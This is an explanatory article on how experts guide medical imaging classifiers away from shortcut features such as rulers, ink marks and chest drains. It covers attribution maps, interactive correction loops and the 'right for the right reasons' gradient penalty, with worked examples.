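# How human experts guide which features an AI model uses, with tumour detection in medical scans as the example

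## What does it mean to tell a model which features to use?

Feature guidance is information from an expert about which properties of an image should decide a model's output, given in addition to the correct answer. A feature is anything in the image that the model can use, such as the ragged edge of a lesion, the density of the tissue around it, or a ruler that someone laid beside a mole before taking the photograph. Radiologists, pathologists and dermatologists spend years learning which features matter, but the usual way of training a medical imaging model does not pass on any of this knowledge directly. Developers supply scans and diagnoses, and the model comes to rely on whatever regularities connect the two. Some of those regularities are shortcuts, which are features that predict the diagnosis in the training data but not where doctors will later use the model. Feature guidance is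 mainly an attempt to steer the model away from shortcuts.

### Learning from labels alone

The models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a scan as a grid of pixel brightnesses and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". The training program compares these scores with an expert's label for the scan and expresses the disagreement as a single number, the loss. Classification commonly uses cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the score for the correct answer. If the scan shows a tumour, a "tumour" score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30. The program then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts each weight slightly in the direction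 that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch of scans.

This procedure doesn't specify a place in the image or a reason for the label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, call this difficulty "credit assignment", because many features of an example could account for its label and the algorithm needs a lot of data to determine which ones did.

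Sometimes no amount of data can determine which features a model should use. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built a set of five-by-five-pixel images that a network could classify perfectly using either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Their network relied on the corners every time they trained it from scratch. When they added a penalty for relying on the corners, it used the top row instead. Marking the corners in 50 examples (0.2% of the data) was enough, provided that every training batch contained some of those examples. Neither rule is better in this toy problem, but on a medical scan, one of two equally accurate rules might be based on the disease itself.

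### What the model produces, and how to score it

"Detecting a tumour" can mean three tasks. Classification labels the whole image as cancer or no cancer. Detection finds each suspicious object and gives its position, usually as a box. Segmentation assigns every pixel to tumour or background, tracing an outline. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) treats all three as classification, at the level of the image, the object and the pixel. A segmentation model already receives the expert's outline in training, because the outline is the correct answer it has to reproduce. For a classifier, whose label is a single word, the same outline is extra information. Most of the work on guiding features concerns classifiers.

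The standard score for a classifier is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average. The AUC does not depend on the threshold a clinic chooses for counting a scan as positive, where a lower threshold catches more tumours but causes more false alarms. Suppose two scans with tumours score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The tumour scan has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

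A good AUC does not show that the model found the tumour. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) illustrates this with two predictions that both have a very high score, although one misses the annotated object completely. Both count as correct when they are scored at the level of the whole image.

To judge location, researchers measure overlap between the region that a model marks, P, and the reference region that an expert drew, G:

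Dice = 2 |G ∩ P| / (|G| + |P|)

IoU = |G ∩ P| / |G ∪ P|

Dice and IoU (intersection over union) both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. If a tumour and a prediction each cover 100 pixels and share 60, Dice is 120/200, or 0.60. Together they cover 140 pixels, so IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes IoU as stricter towards partial overlap. IoU does give the lower number, but for any single pair of regions it can be calculated from Dice (IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice)), so both metrics always agree on which of two predictions for a scan is better. The same error lowers the score more on a small tumour than on a large one. A prediction of the right size and shape that lies four pixels too far to one side has a Dice of 0.60 on a tumour of 10 by 10 pixels, but 0.90 on one of 40 by 40. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke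 and colleagues, 2022), an international consortium's recommendations on validating image analysis, lists using Dice on particularly small structures, which early tumours often are, among the common errors in choosing metrics.

### Three things called attention

People who write about guidance often say that a model should "attend" to the tumour. The word has three meanings here, and switching between them causes much confusion.

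In some networks, attention is a set of weights. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes, for each patch, how much information to draw from every other patch. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and adds one token that gathers information for the final decision. The weights between that token and the patches form a picture called an attention map. These weights are only part of the calculation that produces the diagnosis, because the network does a good deal more with the information after the weights have routed it.

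An attribution map (or saliency map) is a picture, computed separately from the model's prediction, that estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the output. The simplest method is to cover one small area, run the model again, record how far the tumour score falls, and repeat across the image. Faster methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Grad-CAM, the best known of these, takes the grids of numbers that a network computes in one of its last layers and weights them by their gradients. The resulting map is coarse, often only 14 by 14 cells stretched over the whole scan.

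Human attention is where a person looks. An eye tracker records each fixation and how long it lasts, and software blurs these points into a heat map.

The three need not agree, and in practice they often don't. Chung and colleagues trained a vision transformer to recognise breast tumours on MRI and asked medical experts to draw a box around the disease in 50 images. For the same network, the strongest point of the map fell inside the box in 5 images with Grad-CAM, 26 with the attention map, and 20 with a method designed for transformers, which traces relevance back through all the layers. All the maps overlapped poorly with the boxes, with an average IoU of at most 0.08. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on breast ultrasound and blood cells, where Grad-CAM was more precise and a map built from attention weights was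 more scattered.

A map that misses the tumour may be inaccurate, or it may accurately show that the network relies on something else. Chung and colleagues raise this concern about their own test. But when two maps of the same network peak in different places, they cannot both show where the network's evidence is strongest.

Comparisons with human gaze also give inconsistent results. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, trained several networks on labels alone and compared their maps with eye-tracking records. For a convolutional network (an older type of image model that slides small filters across the picture), the correlation between the Grad-CAM map and human gaze was 0.74 on photographs of birds and 0.15 on chest X-rays. The comparison is rough, because the chest X-rays stand in for tumour scans here and the eye-tracking protocols differed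 between the datasets. Replacing Grad-CAM with a related method raised the chest X-ray correlation to 0.35 without any change to the network, which suggests that some of the gap comes from how the maps are made.

A closer match to human gaze did not go with a better diagnosis either. Stefani and colleagues trained one version of a vision transformer on the X-rays with most of its weights frozen, and its accuracy was 73.8%, against 81.3% for the version they trained in full. The frozen version's maps were more similar to human gaze on one measure (0.65 against 0.48) but less similar on another, plain correlation (−0.04 against 0.16). A claim that a model "looks where doctors look" therefore needs to specify the map and the measure.

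### From highlighted phrases to a loop with an expert

The idea of giving a learning algorithm reasons as well as answers developed in text classification. Zaidan and colleagues had annotators label film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the phrases that justified each label, called rationales. They then made copies of each review with a highlighted phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. They also suggested collecting rationales by eye tracking. Ten years later, Ross and colleagues used the penalty described above to apply expert annotations to neural networks in general. Their best-known test added a grey square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images.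 An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on digits without squares, and penalising reliance on the square brought accuracy back to 96%. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, then included a person in the training process and called the result explanatory interactive learning.

Teso and Kersting's loop has four steps. The model gives an output for an example, an explanation accompanies it, the expert responds, and a program updates the model. A radiologist using such a system to read mammograms does nothing if the diagnosis and the highlighted region are both right. If the diagnosis is wrong, she supplies the correct one without giving feedback on the explanation. The new case is when the diagnosis is right but the explanation is wrong. She then marks the parts that were wrongly shown as relevant. The program makes copies of the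 example with random or borrowed content in those parts and the same label. It retrains the model with the copies included, so the content of the marked area no longer helps to predict the label.

All this assumes that a model's explanations describe its behaviour faithfully. Ross and colleagues state openly that constraining the explanations changes the behaviour only if they do. Maps of the same network can differ greatly, so this assumption is far from certain, and an expert who corrects a misleading map may not change which features the model uses.

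An expert can also contribute without taking part in the full loop, for instance by outlining tumours before training starts and never seeing an explanation. In medical imaging, experts provide four kinds of input.

The most direct way to tell a model which features to use is to mark where they are. The expert draws a box or fills in a mask, an image-sized grid that records which pixels are relevant. A mask specifies where the evidence is but not which of its properties the model should use. If an expert outlines a breast mass, for example, the model could still rely on the mass's size, density or margin.

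Gaze also shows where the relevant features are, but the expert does not have to draw anything. *From Gaze to Insight* (2025) treats gaze as a substitute for detailed outlines because medical professionals typically fixate on the regions that matter for the diagnosis, though it notes that the recordings also contain stray fixations. Unlike a mask, gaze also has an order. *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) divides earlier work into two groups. Most of it turns fixations into a static heat map that supervises the model, which loses the sequence in which the radiologist gathered and compared evidence. A smaller body of work keeps the sequence, but usually only to predict where a reader will look next.

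An expert can guide a model by naming the medical signs that should lead to a diagnosis. A sign is a finding that clinicians use in diagnosis, such as a spiculated (spiky) margin. Naming the signs specifies which findings matter, information that is missing from an outline because it only marks a position. However, a model can still name a sign correctly by relying on other features of the image.

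Correction after training differs from the other kinds of guidance in its timing. The expert inspects a trained model, finds that it relies on something irrelevant, and has it changed. The correction may concern a place, a sign or a rule. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways of applying such feedback to a model: altering the training data, adding a term to the loss, setting the model's parameters directly, or adjusting its outputs.

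### Why this differs from labelling more cases

An expert could also spend the time diagnosing more scans. Active learning makes this more efficient by picking the cases on which the model is least certain and asking only for their labels. Teso and colleagues use EluciDebug, an early system for sorting email, to illustrate how labelling differs from telling a model which features to use. With labels alone, a user can mark a colleague's message about baseball as personal and hope that the program generalizes correctly. EluciDebug showed users the words it used to sort messages and let them turn the weight of each one up or down.

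Most of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators took about twice as long when they highlighted reasons for their verdict as when they gave the verdict alone, so 800 reviews with rationales took about as much time as 1,600 without. Training on the 800 gave an accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 88.5% for the 1,600. This advantage is small and comes only from film reviews, and Zaidan and colleagues did not claim to have shown that rationales work better than extra documents.

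The case for guidance is stronger when two features, such as a tumour and a ruler, always appear together in the data. More labels help if some of the new cases separate the two, for example images of tumours without the ruler. If the new cases come from the same clinic with the same habits, a rule based on the tumour and a rule based on the ruler will still fit the data equally well after ten thousand more diagnoses. An expert who knows what a tumour looks like can eliminate the second rule with a few marks.

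## Why do models learn the wrong features, and can an expert tell?

Suppose a clinic trains a model on 1,000 photographs of moles, half of them malignant. Its doctors tend to place a ruler beside a mole that worries them, so a ruler appears in 450 of the malignant images and 50 of the benign ones. The rule "a ruler means cancer" is right for 450 malignant and 450 benign images, or 90%. A rule that uses the shape of the mole's border is right for 85%. At a second clinic, rulers are equally common in both classes. The border rule still scores 85% there, but the ruler rule scores 50%, no better than chance.

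The training program has images only from the first clinic, where relying on the ruler gives a lower loss than relying on the border. If a model outputs 0.9 for whichever class the ruler indicates, its average cross-entropy loss is 0.33. If it outputs 0.85 for whichever class the border indicates, the loss is 0.42. A network can also use both features, which reduces the loss to 0.22 if the two rules make their mistakes independently. But this network still gives the ruler more weight. A smooth-edged mole beside a ruler gets a cancer score of 0.61, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model diagnoses cancer. All its diagnoses match those of the ruler rule, and its accuracy at the second clinic is 50% even though it has learned something true about borders. Testing it on more photographs from the first clinic wouldn't reveal the problem, because the ruler predicts the diagnosis well there.

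A network may also learn a shortcut when the proper feature is just as accurate, much as the network of Ross and colleagues always relied on the corner pixels. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) generated images whose class depended on whether they contained one cross or two. They also put a small box in the bottom left corner for one class and the bottom right for the other, so both features predicted the class perfectly in the 500 training images. An ordinary network learned the position of the box. When the researchers swapped the corners in new images, the network's AUC was 0, meaning that it ranked every positive image below every negative one.

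### Documented cases

The ruler problem exists in practice. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested a commercial melanoma classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. They started with close-up photographs of 130 skin lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) and digitally added different manufacturers' scale bars, changing nothing else. Without a scale bar, the classifier correctly cleared 87.9% of the harmless moles (its specificity). Four of the six scale bars reduced this to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means that the classifier called every harmless mole a melanoma.

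Only two of the scale bars significantly reduced the AUC, though. Every image in a set had the same scale bar, and a bar that raises all the scores by a similar amount leaves their order mostly unchanged. A clinic that uses a fixed threshold would still get many false alarms.

Ink has a similar effect. Surgeons mark suspicious lesions with a violet pen, and *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a model on photographs of 130 lesions before and after inking. Specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, as the number of harmless moles flagged as melanoma rose from 17 to 58 out of 107. This is probably because ink was more common around melanomas in the training images, but the experiment measured only the ink's effect, not its cause.

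Most of the other well-measured cases come from chest X-rays, which stand in for tumour scans here. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model trained on a large public dataset. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases already had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The model was therefore worse at detecting pneumothorax in patients who had not yet been treated, and who most needed it to be found.

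This shortcut can also look like sex bias. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why pneumothorax models perform differently on male and female patients. Drains were more common in one sex than in the other. When the researchers balanced the data to remove that imbalance, the difference in performance was no longer significant.

A model can also exploit the hospital that a scan came from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Because of this gap, a program that ignored the images and ranked all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients had an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on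 new scans from the two combined. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank patients, it reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans and 0.733 on the NIH scans.

On scans from Indiana, which the network had never seen, the AUC was 0.815, higher than the 0.756 and 0.725 of networks trained on a single hospital. Combining the hospitals had therefore made the internal test misleading without making the model worse at Indiana. A controlled version of the experiment provides better evidence of harm. Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 at Indiana. When they raised the rate at Mount Sinai to 9.9% and cut it to 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the AUC at Indiana fell to 0.641. Indiana had only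 39 cases of pneumonia, so the external figures are uncertain, but the rise in the internal score was large and came only from the correlation between hospital and disease.

These results are several years old, and newer tests show a smaller loss in ranking but serious trouble with thresholds. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them in California and Vietnam. For their convolutional network, a DenseNet-121, the average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 in California. In Vietnam it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the labels there were cleaner. However, when the researchers kept the thresholds chosen at NIH, the share of patients with fluid in the lungs whom the network flagged fell from 42.4% to 0.8% in California, even though its AUC for this finding stayed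 above 0.82. This shows, as the scale bars did, that a model can still rank patients reasonably well and yet be useless at the threshold a hospital uses. The study doesn't trace the failure to a particular shortcut.

### Where the misleading feature lies

A shortcut's position relative to the disease affects whether an expert can see it or rule it out by marking a region.

Misleading features that lie away from the lesion are the easiest to deal with, because cropping usually removes them. They include rulers, ink beside a mole, and the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right. In the ink study, cropping the marked photographs to the lesion raised specificity to 97.2%, compared with 84.1% for the full photographs without ink. The surrounding skin may have contained other misleading features, or the closer view may have helped the classifier.

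Other shortcuts overlap the lesion. A chest drain runs into the same space as the leaked air, so an outline around the pneumothorax will often include part of the drain. In tumour imaging, the metal clip that radiologists leave in a breast mass after a biopsy could cause the same problem. Cropping cannot separate the shortcut from the lesion, and an expert who confirms that the model "uses the right area" may be approving the shortcut.

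The most awkward shortcuts are spread over the whole image, such as the slight traces left by scanners, exposure settings and file compression. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays. They then divided the image into 49 areas and calculated each one's contribution. On average, 36 of the areas were each enough to show which hospital it was with at least 95% certainty, so the network could identify the hospital without the metal tokens, although they were a strong clue.

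Models for detecting COVID-19 had the same weakness. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that a model lost half its predictive performance when the researchers tested it on X-rays from another source, and that training on data from a single region did not prevent a similar drop. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reports that networks could still exploit the source of an image to separate COVID-19 from other pneumonia after the researchers cropped the images to the lungs and removed several other known differences between sources. The remaining clues may have included the patient's position, since very ill patients lie down for an X-ray and others stand, or the image characteristics of a machine reserved for one ward.

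### How Grad-CAM works

Experts who want to check a model usually look at an explanation computed after training. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies of radiological cancer imaging published between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 305 (82%) applied an explanation method to a model after training it, including 163 that used visualisation and 111 that used feature relevance scores. Only 21 of the 371 studies used purely models that are interpretable by design. Only 193 studies validated their explanations, of which 104 relied on experts or users and 10 on quantitative metrics.

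Grad-CAM illustrates what such a visualisation contains. By its last layers, a convolutional network has turned the scan into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map responds to one learned pattern, and the number in each cell measures how strongly the network detected the pattern there. Grad-CAM first calculates how much the tumour score would change if the values in a feature map rose slightly, averaged over all its cells. This average is the weight of that feature map:

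w_k = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

Here y is the tumour score before the network converts it to a probability, and A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j. The method then adds up the weighted feature maps cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

M(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j))

Suppose one feature map responds to ragged edges and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to evenly spaced lines and has a weight of 2. A cell at the border of the mole, where the edge response is 4, gets a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. A cell on the ruler, where the line response is 3, gets a value of 3 × 2 = 6. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it, and the ruler appears three times as bright as the border. In a common setup, the image is 224 by 224 pixels and the grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels,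 which is larger than many small tumours would be. Each cell's value also depends on parts of the image well outside the area it covers.

Some networks, including the DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues tested, average each feature map just before the final decision. For these networks, adding up all the heatmap's cells before removing the negative values gives the tumour score, apart from a constant. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the heatmap only redistributes the score across its cells and is not independent evidence about the decision.

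An expert can therefore use the map to spot a ruler at the edge of the picture. The map is much less useful for a drain inside a pneumothorax, because a bright patch there could come from the drain or the pneumothorax. A scanner signature may brighten most of the map or no particular part of it. When Zech and colleagues made similar maps for their hospital-identifying network, so many areas contributed that the metal tokens stood out only after they subtracted the scores for the other hospitals and then the average.

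As with the breast MRI maps, the result also depends on the choice of method. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, measured how much of a skin lesion classifier's attribution fell on regions known to be irrelevant. For the same classifier, the share was 33% with a simple gradient method, 35% with Grad-CAM, and 64% with LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simpler model to the resulting changes in the output. An expert could therefore be mildly or seriously worried about the same classifier, depending on which method the hospital's software used.

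### Testing the maps against radiologists

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues released a benchmark for comparing attribution maps with radiologists. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes how radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The benchmark also includes radiologists' attempts to locate the findings, to estimate how well people agree with each other. Its main measure, the hit rate, is the share of findings where the map's brightest point, or the point a radiologist chose, falls inside the reference outline.

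Chapagai and colleagues ran their networks on 520 findings from this benchmark. The radiologists' hit rate was 0.888, while Grad-CAM reached 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the vision transformer. Results varied widely between findings. The convolutional network's map hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time on the NIH images, but thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time on the Vietnamese images. The heart is large and in a predictable place, whereas tumours are often small and in less predictable places. The benchmark provides little direct evidence about tumours, since only 10 of the 720 Stanford X-rays in the study showed a lung lesion.

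An overlap score can leave out the false alarms that a ruler or an ink mark causes, because a false alarm has no true region to compare with. According to *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), the overlap score of Saporta and colleagues included only findings that the model had correctly reported.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a hospital could use the map to spot that a particular result is wrong. For each decision, they divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, this ratio is 1.6. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives a ratio of 1. If doctors can recognise errors by noticing that the attribution is in the wrong place, correct findings should have higher ratios than false alarms.

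For the convolutional network, the ratio mostly did not distinguish correct findings from false alarms. The probability that a correct finding had a higher ratio than a false alarm was about chance at NIH (0.484) and Stanford (0.487), and 0.618 in Vietnam. The distance between the model's score and its threshold, a simple measure of confidence, did better at all three sites (0.646, 0.607 and 0.685). Adding the ratio to a detector that already used confidence never improved it by more than 0.011. In Vietnam it made the detector worse, because more concentrated maps had been associated with slightly more errors at NIH but were associated with fewer errors in Vietnam.

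This is the largest of these tests, with 303,768 decisions per network, but its measure is crude. It counts attribution on a chest drain as attribution inside the chest, so a network with a high ratio could still rely on the drain as a shortcut. The result is evidence against using the maps as an automatic alarm, but weaker evidence against having a radiologist examine each one closely.

### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

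Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on models in which they had planted shortcuts. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. They counted a model as dependent on the shortcut if adding it to clean images from other classes made the model predict the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time. They then compared attribution maps from these models with maps from sound ones, using four methods that did not include Grad-CAM.

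When the tag was in the picture, the maps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model was ignoring it, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61, so an expert could see a bright tag and reject a sound model. An expert who inspected only images without a tag could not see from the maps that a model relied on it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

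Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw explanations and others saw only the model's answers. Participants who had received no warning about possible shortcuts gave a classifier that relied on one a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three types of explanation. The explanations made them a little more cautious, but no group clearly rejected the model. Among participants who had received a warning, the only group that clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2, saw explanations from a method called TCAV. TCAV measures how much a concept, such as the planted tag, influences the output, but someone has to think of the concept first.

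The participants were not radiologists and the images were of dogs, so the study doesn't measure what a specialist would notice on a scan. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the broader conclusion. It proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But an explanation can contain information that a person doesn't recognise. In the ink study, the heat maps did connect the blue markings with the false alarms, but the researchers had applied the ink themselves and knew what to look for, so the result doesn't show that people would recognise a shortcut they didn't already know about.

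A model can produce a convincing attribution map and still fail for a reason the map doesn't show. Viviano and colleagues found no strong link between better attribution and better performance on new data, and suggest that the cause of a failure may not always lie in a specific part of the image.

Experts have had more success by examining errors. A radiologist found the chest drain problem by looking through the pneumothorax cases that the model had missed and noticing how many had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was present and measured the difference in the model's performance. They also tried to automate the search by grouping test images according to the network's internal features and comparing error rates between groups. In the group with many errors, 17% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with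 few. The same procedure did not usefully separate a set of bone X-rays.

The usual approach is to compare results by age, sex or another recorded category, but this finds only problems that correspond to one of those categories. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises this objection for differences in how images were acquired, which hospital records often omit. It also questions grouping images by the network's internal features, arguing that training encourages a network to discard irrelevant variation. But in Zech and colleagues' data, the hospital accounted for more of the variation in the images' features than pneumonia did, so networks don't always discard irrelevant variation.

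The expert who can identify a shortcut may not be the one who knows most about the disease. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient from emergency department X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand, but a technician from either department could probably have told them.

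## How do an expert's markings on a scan enter training?

An expert's markings can enter training as extra examples whose irrelevant parts the program has altered, or as an extra term in the loss that grows when the model relies on those parts. The expert can draw all the marks before training starts or respond to the model's explanations one scan at a time.

### One round of the loop

Explanatory interactive learning (XIL), introduced by Teso and Kersting, starts with a model trained on a small set of labelled scans. In each round, the program selects an unlabelled scan and shows the expert the model's diagnosis and an attribution map. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes the three cases that can follow.

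If the model is "right for the right reasons", the scan goes into the training data with its label. If it is "wrong for the wrong reasons", the expert supplies only the correct diagnosis. This version of the loop assumes that a wrong answer always had wrong reasons, but a model can locate a breast mass correctly and still misjudge its margin. The expert has no way to record that.

The method is designed for models that are right for the wrong reasons. If the model recognises a malignant mole by the ruler in the image, the expert marks the ruler. The program uses her mark to make either altered copies of the image or a mask for the loss, then retrains the model. This repeats until she has answered a fixed number of questions or the model is good enough.

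In *CAIPI in Practice*, Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022) also asked for a corrected explanation when the model's answer was wrong. Their network had to distinguish chest CT images from abdominal ones, and the additional corrections made no clear difference to its accuracy or explanations.

Curci and Esposito, in *An AI Act-Driven Design for Detecting Brain Tumors through Reconfiguration*, propose an interface that divides an MRI scan into clickable patches. A physician who sees a tumour outside the area that the Grad-CAM map highlights clicks the patches that contain it. She also rates her confidence, so that the program can give less weight to corrections she is unsure about. They had a working classifier but had not yet built the feedback loop, so the paper provides no evidence about whether the corrections would help.

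### A test on sugar beet

In the first test of the loop on a real scientific problem, Schramowski and colleagues trained networks to distinguish healthy sugar beet from plants that they had infected with Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease. They had 2,410 images of leaf discs on agar, a nutrient jelly, and 1,906 of the images were of discs from infected plants. A hyperspectral camera recorded each disc at many wavelengths, from violet to near infrared, and the researchers made ordinary colour images from three of those wavelengths.

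The networks did suspiciously well, given that only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for healthy and infected leaves, was 99% with the hyperspectral images and 89% with the colour images. When the hyperspectral network classified a leaf as infected, its Grad-CAM map highlighted the agar, even if the leaf had spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones.

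A plant expert looked at the maps and decided that the background is never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers applied this rule to every image, using a mask of the leaf tissue, and retrained the networks with a penalty for relying on anything outside the leaf. Nobody corrected images one by one, so the experiment tests the penalty more than the interaction with the expert.

The retrained hyperspectral network had a balanced accuracy of 95%, and its maps highlighted leaf tissue, often the spots. But the researchers had chosen the strength of the penalty by looking at the maps, so the maps are weak evidence that the correction worked. A better test was to replace the background of the test images with a uniform colour. With the average colour of the background, the original network scored 81% and the retrained one 87%. With the average colour of the whole image, the original scored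 50%, which is chance, and the retrained one 82%. The original network's four-point lead on the unaltered images probably came from using the agar.

The correction failed on the colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalties whose strengths varied 10,000-fold, but none made the network ignore the background completely. They attribute this to the colour network having less other information to use, since the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the colour images' range. A penalty can discourage a network from using a shortcut, but the network still needs another feature that predicts the answer.

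The paper also reports a survey of 106 people who watched a simulated model learn a simple rule about black-and-white images, with its accuracy rising from 50% to 100% over 30 images. Participants who saw no explanations, or explanations that settled on the right rule, trusted the model more by the end. Trust did not rise significantly among those who saw explanations settle on a wrong rule, even though the model's last ten answers were all correct. This is a stronger reaction than Adebayo and colleagues saw with dog breeds, probably because the researchers had told these participants the correct rule at the start.

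### Penalising the gradient

The penalty in the leaf experiment is a variant of the "right for the right reasons" loss of Ross and colleagues. For one scan, the loss is

L = −log p_correct + λ Σ_d ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k )²

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. In the second, x_d is the brightness of pixel d, p_k is the model's score for class k, and A_d is 1 for pixels outside the expert's mask and 0 for pixels inside it. The derivative measures how much the logarithms of the scores would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. (The full version also has a standard term that keeps the weights small.)

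A model with only two inputs shows how this works. Let x₁ be the strength of a lesion feature and x₂ the strength of a ruler feature, and let the tumour score be

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

The expert has marked the ruler as irrelevant, so the penalty applies only to x₂. As x₂ increases, log p changes at a rate of w₂(1 − p), and log(1 − p), the logarithm of the "no tumour" score, changes at a rate of −w₂p. Their sum changes at a rate of w₂(1 − 2p), so the penalty is λw₂²(1 − 2p)².

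Suppose a scan of a tumour has x₁ = 1.04 and x₂ = 0.58. A model with weights (1, 2), which relies mostly on the ruler, and a model with weights (2, 0.2), which relies mostly on the lesion, both give it a score of 0.9. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.11, so training on the labels alone would not favour either. With λ = 1, the penalty is (2 × −0.8)² = 2.56 for the ruler-based model and (0.2 × −0.8)² = 0.0256 for the lesion-based model, so training now favours the lesion-based model.

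The factor (1 − 2p) creates a blind spot, however. At p = 0.5 it is zero, because a stronger ruler raises the logarithm of one score exactly as fast as it lowers the logarithm of the other. The penalty therefore vanishes for scans on which the model is undecided, where a ruler could most easily tip the diagnosis. Other gradients have blind spots elsewhere. For a ruler weight of 2 and λ = 1, the penalty would be:

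| Tumour score p | Sum of both log scores | Log score of the predicted class | The score p itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 3.84 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

Ross and colleagues found that penalising log scores worked best. Summing the scores over all classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class, though the two were comparable.

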